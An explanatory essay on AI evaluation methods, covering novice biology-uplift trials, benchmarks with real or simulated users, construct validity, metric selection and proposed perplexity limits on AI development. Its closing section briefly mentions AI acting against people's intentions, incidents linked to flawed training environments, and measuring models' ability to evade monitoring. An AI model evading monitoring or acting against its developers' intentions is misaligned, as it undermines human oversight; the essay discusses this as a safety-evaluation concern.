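Governments and AI companies worry that AI could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Safety assessors test the AI alone for relevant knowledge, and they run trials with novices to see whether people can use that knowledge. Tests of the AI alone are quick, so a developer can repeat them for every new model. A low score is somewhat reassuring, because a model that lacks expert knowledge can't pass much of it on. But a high score doesn't establish whether a beginner would ask the right questions, spot wrong answers and manage the physical work.

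By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on some written tests of biology and laboratory problem-solving. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Participants worked by themselves in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and assessors didn't know which group the work came from.

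Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference wasn't significant, but with only nine completions, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The interval runs from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so the trial had much less power than they intended.

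They also combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely as people without it to succeed on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Partial credit therefore gives a more worrying picture than all-or-nothing marking, as it can on benchmarks. Someone who gets further may still not finish, but might with more time.

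Trials of computer-based tasks have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The exception was a long-form test, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well.

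*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier studies of misuse.

| Study | Participants | Overall finding |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic laboratory study, 2025 | 8 people | No evidence of uplift |
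| Laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 people | Trend in favour of AI, but too small to tell |

The same list includes a trial that reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The larger effects come from newer models, but the studies also used different tasks and people, so they can't show whether the danger is growing.

Hong and colleagues' result may mean that written tests overstate the practical risk. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask, and no written answer can replace hands-on practice. On the task where the researchers could check, people who used the AI more didn't do better. The developers had also left their safety filters off for the trial, so the public would usually get less help than the participants did.

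The other reading is that the trial came too early and tested the wrong people. The models date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and many people now have far more practice. All were beginners working alone, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained biologist or a group would perform. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

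I'd put more weight on the first reading for the chatbots of 2025 and on the second for current systems.

The trial makes it unlikely that those chatbots turned many untrained people into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, and it offers little reassurance about models several generations newer.

Some researchers would drop significance tests for such studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed records seem more useful than a count of nine completions. But a developer that has promised extra safeguards once a model gives novices substantial help has to decide whether a model has reached that point, which is harder without an estimate of the size of the effect.

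Trials with novices are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A developer could test every new model without human users, and repeat the trial with novices whenever a model scored well above those used in the last trial. Until the new trial was finished, the developer would have to decide on safeguards without knowing how much the new model helps novices.

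## Benchmarks that include real or simulated users

Some newer benchmarks try to combine the speed of an ordinary test with the realism of a trial by adding a user, either a real person or a language model simulating one.

### From a fixed question to a conversation

In an ordinary benchmark, the model gets the whole question at once and the evaluator scores its reply. The designer of an interactive benchmark has to decide who opens the conversation, what the user knows, when the session ends and whose final answer counts.

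One question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 doesn't round to 500 to the nearest hundred. A model that sees the whole question only has to do the arithmetic. But a person might start the conversation with "what rounds to 500?" without listing the options. The model can then explain rounding correctly without giving the answer, 559. If the session ends after one reply, the model can't ask for the options and then answer. If the person's choice is scored, it can be wrong even after a correct explanation, or right after a useless one.

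This test measures the person and the AI together because it scores the person's choice. τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, instead scores the agent's changes to the company's database, so it measures the AI's work for a customer.

### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning into conversations. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Participants opened each conversation, could ask whatever they liked and then submitted an answer, earning ten cents if it was right. Some had to try each of the nine questions alone first, while others went straight to the chatbot. The published data, which include two pilots, contain 7,336 conversations.

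The AI-alone score was a poor guide to how people did with the AI. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, its score differed from the joint score by 21 points on average. When it could write out its working, the difference fell to 10 points. Across questions, the correlation between this second AI-alone score and the joint score was about 0.45, so one accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch is noise, because few people answered each question. But Chang and colleagues calculate that, even with this noise, the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if people using the AI had scored the same as the AI alone.

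The gap between the two models also narrowed when people used them. On its own, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points, but people using GPT-4o led people using Llama by only 9 points, or 5 if they had tried the question first. A company might accept that smaller loss for a model that can run on a phone.

Whether people seem to hold a model back can also depend on how the evaluator tests the model alone. On college maths, GPT-4o did significantly better alone than people did with it if it could write out its working, but not if it had to reply with one letter. This may partly explain why Riedl and Weidmann, who seem to have used the same data, found that people with GPT-4o did better than the model alone.

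Most of the errors people introduced came from what they typed. The researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o alone got right in all 50 attempts but that a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out something essential. The ChatBench percentages are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, by contrast, the larger loss of accuracy came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

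The researchers then trained a simulated user on the conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159.

| Method of predicting the joint score | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, with working | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

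Before training, the simulated user predicted the joint scores less accurately than a test with no user. It rarely made human mistakes, so it produced far too many perfect scores. Training helped a lot, although for Llama the result was only slightly better than testing the model alone and letting it show its working. The evaluation of the simulated user covered new questions but the same two models. A developer would want to predict how people will do with a new model, which could be harder.

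### A simulated customer who has to act

The customer in τ-bench only talks, but *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom helpdesk where the customer must also act. The agent can change the customer's account, for example by enabling roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or restart the phone. A language model plays the customer and operates a mock phone. At the end, a program checks whether the fault is gone. The designers build tasks by combining simple faults, so they can add a fault to make a task harder and still know it has a solution.

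To measure how much difficulty the customer adds, the researchers also let the agent operate the phone itself. Success rates were 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a customer instead. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is a good way to separate solving a problem from explaining the solution. The separation is imperfect because the agent working alone also got a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success.

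Simulated customers also make mistakes. People who checked samples of the conversations found at least one customer error in 40% of retail conversations, 47% of airline ones and 16% of telecom ones, where the mock phone limits what the customer can make up. Errors made the task impossible in 12% of retail, 13% of airline and 6% of telecom conversations. Errors that make the task impossible lower pass^k the most. If the customer made 12% of conversations impossible at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 36%.

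### The case for scoring teams

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. These would let evaluators measure directly whether a system is helpful and easy to understand, and would encourage developers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks that test AI alone seldom reward asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or adapting to someone's expertise. They cite earlier research showing that making an AI more accurate can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will fail.

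The results from ChatBench and τ²-bench support the claim that tests of AI alone miss something important. The claim about developers' incentives is more doubtful. A developer could top a leaderboard for human-AI teams by building an AI so good that people only had to copy its answers. To reward AI that complements people, the leaderboard would also have to report how much better the team does than the AI alone.

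Kulveit and colleagues' three tiers of evaluation, mentioned earlier, differ in purpose and cost.

| Tier | Main use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Screening for basic capability | Low |
| AI with simulated users | Rapid work on how the AI collaborates | Moderate |
| AI with real participants | Systems close to release, and first measurements in a new field | High |

Their suggested first project would use real issues from open-source software to compare four conditions: developers alone, developers working with an AI in real time, developers using an AI that works separately and hands over its results, and the AI alone. Evaluators would record how many issues were resolved, how often people rightly accepted or overrode the AI, and how well people did without the AI before and after working with it.

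The cost of including users in a benchmark varies a great deal. Base pay in ChatBench's main study was about 56 cents per conversation, before bonuses and fees. A conversation between GPT-4.1 and a simulated customer in τ²-bench cost about 15 cents. Simulation therefore saves less money than one might expect on short questions that anyone can try. It saves far more when the participants would have to be doctors or engineers, and it avoids recruitment and ethics approval in either case.

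People also differ in skill and motivation, which makes results harder to repeat. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can use larger samples, test the same people under each condition and measure how well each person works with AI.

Model turnover is harder to deal with. The models tested in ChatBench and CentaurEval are already out of date. Repeating either study with a new model wouldn't show how much of any change came from the model, because people have become more practised with AI in the meantime. Researchers would need to test an old model alongside the new one each time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, lists its centaur evaluations as still in preparation.

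The AI-alone score is the right one for some systems. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself, though they note that people also monitor the cars and may have to take over. An agent that processes refunds overnight has nobody to correct it, so a joint score could mislead its owner by hiding failures that a person caught during the test.

### How closely simulated users match people

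Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with real people. In one of them, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

| | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
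| Messages that were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that were short | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |

Simulated customers tended to give their details all at once and seldom lost their temper, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode" for the agent. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic at simulating customers. A prompt based on the study's findings made one simulator more realistic in some ways but less realistic overall. The human customers in the study were paid participants following a script, so real customers with a cancelled flight may be even less like the simulators.

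Participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They judged 71% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the successful ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. This doesn't necessarily mean that the automatic score is wrong, since a customer may be delighted to get a refund that the company's rules forbid. But a company would want to know both the automatic score and the customer's judgment.

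*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent. Across the full set of retail tasks, the agent's score ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which model played the customer. A difference that large could change the rankings on a close leaderboard if developers choose their own simulators.

The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people, choosing three at each of six levels of success with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate was 45% with American participants, close to the simulated average of 50%, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance probably explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks, because each had only five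 simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 31% would fail all five about 16% of the time.

A simulator can also represent some people better than others. The agent succeeded on 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success rates between the groups was 19 points. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss these gaps in success.

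A developer who relies on simulated users might also fix the wrong problem. In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. With people, the user more often caused the failure, for instance by misunderstanding a request or following only part of the instructions.

Simulation is good enough for finding crashes, comparing many early versions of an agent and choosing which to test further. For a leaderboard, simulated users mainly have to rank agents in the same order as real users do. If simulation raises every agent's score by 14 points, the ranking is still right. But simulation could underrate an agent that is unusually good with terse or confused customers. Neither study shows whether the rankings match, because each compared real and simulated users mainly with a single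 agent. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

### Measuring what a joint workflow leaves out

An organisation that already uses AI sees only how the human and the AI perform together. To get the missing baselines, it has to replay some tasks with the human alone or the AI alone. Replaying everything would cost too much, so Khosravi and Huo propose a rule for choosing which replays to run.

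The evaluator starts with a small pilot in which all three arrangements handle the same tasks. The pilot gives a rough estimate of the workflow's gain over each baseline and shows how well recorded information, such as running time or failed tests, predicts each baseline's score.

The evaluator then gives every remaining task two replay probabilities, one for each baseline:

q = √(λs / (ηd²c))

Here s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing result, c is the cost of the replay, and d is the pilot's estimate of how far the workflow's gain exceeds the required minimum. The weight λ is larger for whichever comparison needs more evidence, and the evaluator adjusts η until the replays use up the budget. Every task has at least a minimum probability of being replayed. Other things being equal, a task with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to be replayed, and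 one that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely. If doctors with AI seem to be 18 points better than doctors alone but only 3 points better than the AI alone, the rule gives more weight to the second comparison.

Next, the evaluator draws the replays at random and estimates the gain on each task as

T − m − (R/q)(Y − m)

where T is the joint score, m is the predicted baseline, Y is the baseline's actual score if there was a replay, and R is 1 for a replay and 0 otherwise. Suppose a doctor using AI gets a case right (T = 1), the prediction for the doctor alone is 0.7, and the chance of a replay is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 0.3. If there is a replay and the doctor alone gets the case wrong, it is 3.8. Averaged over the two possibilities, that makes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 1, which is the true gain. A bad prediction therefore makes the result noisier but doesn't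 bias it. The evaluator concludes that the workflow beats both alternatives only if the lower confidence limits of both average gains are above the required minimums.

Khosravi and Huo tested the rule on simulated data in which the workflow truly beat both. When one comparison was much closer than the other, the rule reached the right conclusion 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for Neyman allocation, a standard method that accounts for uncertainty and cost but not closeness. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, the rule was right 39.1% of the time and Neyman allocation 44.4%. Replaying tasks at a uniform rate also did better than the rule in that case. A small pilot can make one comparison look closer than it is, so that too much of the budget goes to it. A larger pilot helps, but the replay budget doesn't cover it.

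The rule is useful only when the answer is in doubt. In the real chest X-ray data, the model alone scored so far above clinicians using it that the choice of replays didn't matter, so the researchers shifted the average scores closer together. The rule also requires people who haven't already seen the case and are willing to do it without AI, and many of METR's developers were unwilling to work without AI.

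### Judges with and without an algorithm

Some decisions can't be replayed. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether someone under arrest must post cash bail or can go free on a signed promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) analysed 1,891 such cases. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random. The algorithm is a fixed formula that relies mainly on age and criminal history, and is much simpler than a language model.

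A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have done neither if released. The second kind of error can't be observed directly, because nobody sees what that person would have done. But randomisation still lets researchers compare the number of errors with and without the advice.

Suppose there are 100 people in each group. Without the advice, the judge releases 75, of whom 15 offend and 60 don't. With it, the judge releases 73, of whom 14 offend and 59 don't. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both should contain about the same number who wouldn't offend if released. The advice has therefore prevented one harmful release and caused one unnecessary demand for bail. The total number of errors is the same in both groups, although nobody knows what it is.

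In the real cases, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate. The analysis used interim data from the trial.

The algorithm never decided a case alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have performed. Where it recommended release but the judge demanded bail, they allowed for both possible outcomes. Even so, the algorithm alone would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. When they counted only new violent crime as misconduct, the algorithm's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

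A hospital could use the same approach by withholding AI advice on a random sample of cases from the day it introduces the software. This would provide a baseline for unaided staff, and no one would have to repeat a case. The software could also record its own answer on every case at almost no extra cost.

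## Whether a score supports the claim made from it

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. If a company says its model "reasons like a doctor" because it scored 90% on a set of diagnostic cases, that claim could be wrong even if the scoring has no errors, because the score is evidence about something much narrower than a doctor's reasoning.

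### Four tests of "this model reasons like a doctor"

Whether a score supports a claim about an ability depends first on whether the tasks cover that ability. A doctor takes a history, decides what to ask next, notices when a patient isn't ill, and changes the treatment if it fails. Multiple-choice exams test hardly any of this. The New England Journal of Medicine cases that Microsoft used test more of it, because the AI has to ask for information, but they include no healthy patients, so they don't test whether the AI notices when someone isn't ill.

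The score should also track other measures of the same ability, and track measures of different abilities less closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where scores on benchmarks such as MATH and FrontierMath should rise and fall together if they all measure mathematical reasoning. In the simplest version of the statistics,

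score = loading × ability + error

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the ability. If two tests depend on the same ability with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and their errors are unrelated, their standardised scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But if a clinical test had the same correlation with a programming test, it would probably be measuring how good a model is in general, since newer models tend to be better at everything. For the claim about doctors, the evidence is mixed, since systems with high scores on multiple-choice medical exams can do badly on SCT-Bench.

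A high score on written scenarios may not predict results in use. In the British trial with members of the public, chatbots on their own did far better on the scenarios than people did with the chatbots' help. Getting the important facts out of a worried patient is part of a doctor's job, so this result counts against the claim even if the chatbots reasoned well and only the conversation failed.

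A model may also score highly because it saw the cases in training, wrote longer answers than the doctors did, or had a lenient AI grader. Researchers can check for these by using unpublished cases, limiting answer length, and having doctors re-mark a sample.

The word "like" is also ambiguous, since it could mean "as accurately as" or "in the same way as". A fair comparison of accuracy could support the first meaning, but it isn't enough for the second, because two people can reach the same diagnosis in quite different ways. Microsoft's comparison with lone generalists bears only on the first meaning.

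### What 445 benchmarks reported

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers address such questions. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. The team cut these to 522 with help from GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Then 29 experts selected and reviewed the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

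| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Gave a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |

Some of the benchmarks did not define what they measured, and the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. If two models each answer a separate set of 500 questions and score about 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a three-point lead on a leaderboard may be luck.

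The review recommends that benchmark designers define the ability being measured, separate it from other skills, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, check whether models have seen the questions, use statistics, study the errors and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. It illustrates the need for representative tasks with the AIME, a mathematics exam. Students take the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score may therefore not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

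Bean, Kearns and colleagues also apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model can reason correctly on these and still get the arithmetic wrong, so they suggest letting it answer with an expression, such as 48 + 48/2, for a program to evaluate. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths. But models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, so contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, has probably inflated GSM8K scores. Citing those scores as evidence of "logical reasoning" also requires a further argument.

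The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most quoted, such as GDPval. And a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never discusses validity.

### Opposite rankings from the same translations

*On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 systems on translating 2,074 English texts into Chinese, using 15 metrics. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one. COMET is a neural network trained to judge whether the meaning is right. SentTrans turns the original and the translation into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The ranks below are calculated from the published scores.

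| System | BLEU | COMET | SentTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.5 (1st) | 86.9 (1st) | 14.9 (9th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.8 (17th) | 81.1 (14th) | 13.7 (16th) |
| Llama2-Chat-70B | 16.0 (21st) | 53.0 (22nd) | 41.3 (1st) |

The paper says Llama2-Chat-70B was worst on both COMET and BLEU, ranking 23rd. But there were only 22 systems, and on BLEU it was second from last, just ahead of a smaller version of the same model.

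Wang and colleagues mark Llama2-Chat-70B's SentTrans score as anomalous, and all but one of the other systems scored between about 10 and 17. By another metric, the model's translations needed about 22 edits per word to match the human versions, which suggests severe repetition or formatting errors. The model may have left much of the text in English, which would raise its SentTrans score because that metric compares the translation with the English original. The score therefore isn't evidence that the translations were good in some respect. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably show what went wrong.

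Wang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's low scores largely to network timeouts and overloaded servers, which produced empty responses that the metrics scored as terrible translations. Its ranks therefore partly measure how reliable the service was. That matters to a customer who would use the same service, but not to a researcher who wants to know whether training a model to reason makes it a worse translator. Rerunning the failed requests or reporting them separately would have been better.

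An older system, mBART-50, ranked 5th on LASER, which also compares the translation with the original, but 14th on BLEU. It may have kept the meaning while using different words from the human translator. Qwen2.5-72B ranked first on 11 of the 15 metrics, so the choice of metric matters little to someone who only wants the best of these systems, but much more to someone choosing between systems in the middle of the table.

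### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

A researcher who can choose among many metrics can often find one that puts a favourite system ahead. Suppose two systems are equally good, and chance alone decides which one leads on each of ten independent metrics. The favourite will lead on at least one of them 99.9% of the time. At the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers these figures, but researchers can also choose among prompts, subsets of questions, numbers of attempts and ways of counting ties. This can happen without cheating, because someone who gets an odd result from one metric and switches to another may sincerely think the second is better.

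The problem is old. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and identifies 22 recurring concerns, including reliance on single scores and significance thresholds that are too lenient given how much freedom researchers have. Some of these concerns have become less visible in the literature, and institutional checklists for researchers omit many of them.

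Researchers can name their main metric in advance, as the Swedish mammography trial did with interval cancers. This prevents them from switching later to a more favorable metric, but it doesn't ensure that the metric they chose is a good one. If Wang and colleagues had committed to SentTrans, they would have had to rank what may be the worst translator first. Researchers therefore need to be able to correct a flawed metric, provided they also publish the original result.

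Reporting several metrics shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of metric, though readers can then pick whichever one they prefer. Uncertainty estimates show how much a score might vary with a different sample of questions, but a narrow interval doesn't make a bad metric support the claim. A researcher who tests ten metrics can also require a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5% on each, which keeps the chance of getting any false positives across the ten tests to at most 5%.

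Publishing the outputs would probably do the most good, because other people can then rescore them. Schaeffer and colleagues could test their explanation of LaMDA's sudden jumps only because its outputs were available. But published outputs can reveal the questions, which may then end up in the training data of future models. An evaluator who wants to reuse a test could share the outputs privately with other researchers.

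### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a metric that could help determine which models companies build. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. An evaluator takes a passage the model hasn't seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

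perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that training a model to predict text creates most of its intelligence, which other methods then use. He wants developers to set "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each increase, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

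Loss does seem to track something important. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Small differences in loss compound over many tokens. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct 100-token continuation about three million times as probable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

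In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor limit by itself, because it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists his figures for four OpenAI models, which are now well out of date.

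| | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The index is Anthropic's own and may need validating too, but hardly anyone would dispute that o3 was better than GPT-4o at hard problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

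Four models are too few to show how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss in general. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates this from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. But companies under a limit would presumably put more effort into other kinds of training, so scores at fixed perplexity may rise faster than they have in the past.

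Ivanov also found that the result hardly changed with the type of text. This weakens one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that loss fell mainly because the company tests on code and has been training its models on more of it.

An average over tokens can also hide an important mistake. Suppose a model gives a probability of 99.9% to every token of a 1,000-token solution except the last digit, to which it gives 10%. Its perplexity is 1.003, which is nearly perfect, but it would probably get the answer wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that such failures must exist for a broad class of Transformers, the design behind most language models. This matters more for choosing between two similar models than for a limit based on a large body of text.

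Kaplan's argument that perplexity is easy to game is stronger. Developers normally want a low loss, which is hard to fake on text the model hasn't seen, but under a limit they would want a high loss, which is easy to produce. Ivanov points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. A less obvious method would be to have the model give one token in every 500 a probability of one in a billion. That would raise its loss by about 0.04, enough to conceal about three months of progress at the 2026 rate.

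An auditor could defeat that trick by capping how much one token can add to the average. A company could also change how it trains the model or formats the test, which would be harder to catch. The way a model divides text also affects its loss. Two models that give a passage the same overall probability can have losses of 0.80 and 0.64 only because one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Evaluators can correct for this, as Ivanov did, but companies' figures still wouldn't be comparable, because each company currently measures loss on its own code.

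Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that AI will act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is the hardest to test, because no company has yet worked under such a limit.

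In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development, and that it could be one of a larger set of measures.

That seems right, because the limit rests on the claim that people can still understand and monitor any model that stays within it. Neither loss nor a general capability index measures this directly. Kaplan proposes also tracking overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The second of these comes closest to testing the claim, though a test of it would also need validating. If a model had to stay within every limit, o3 could have passed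 on loss and still been stopped by a limit of 145 on Anthropic's index.
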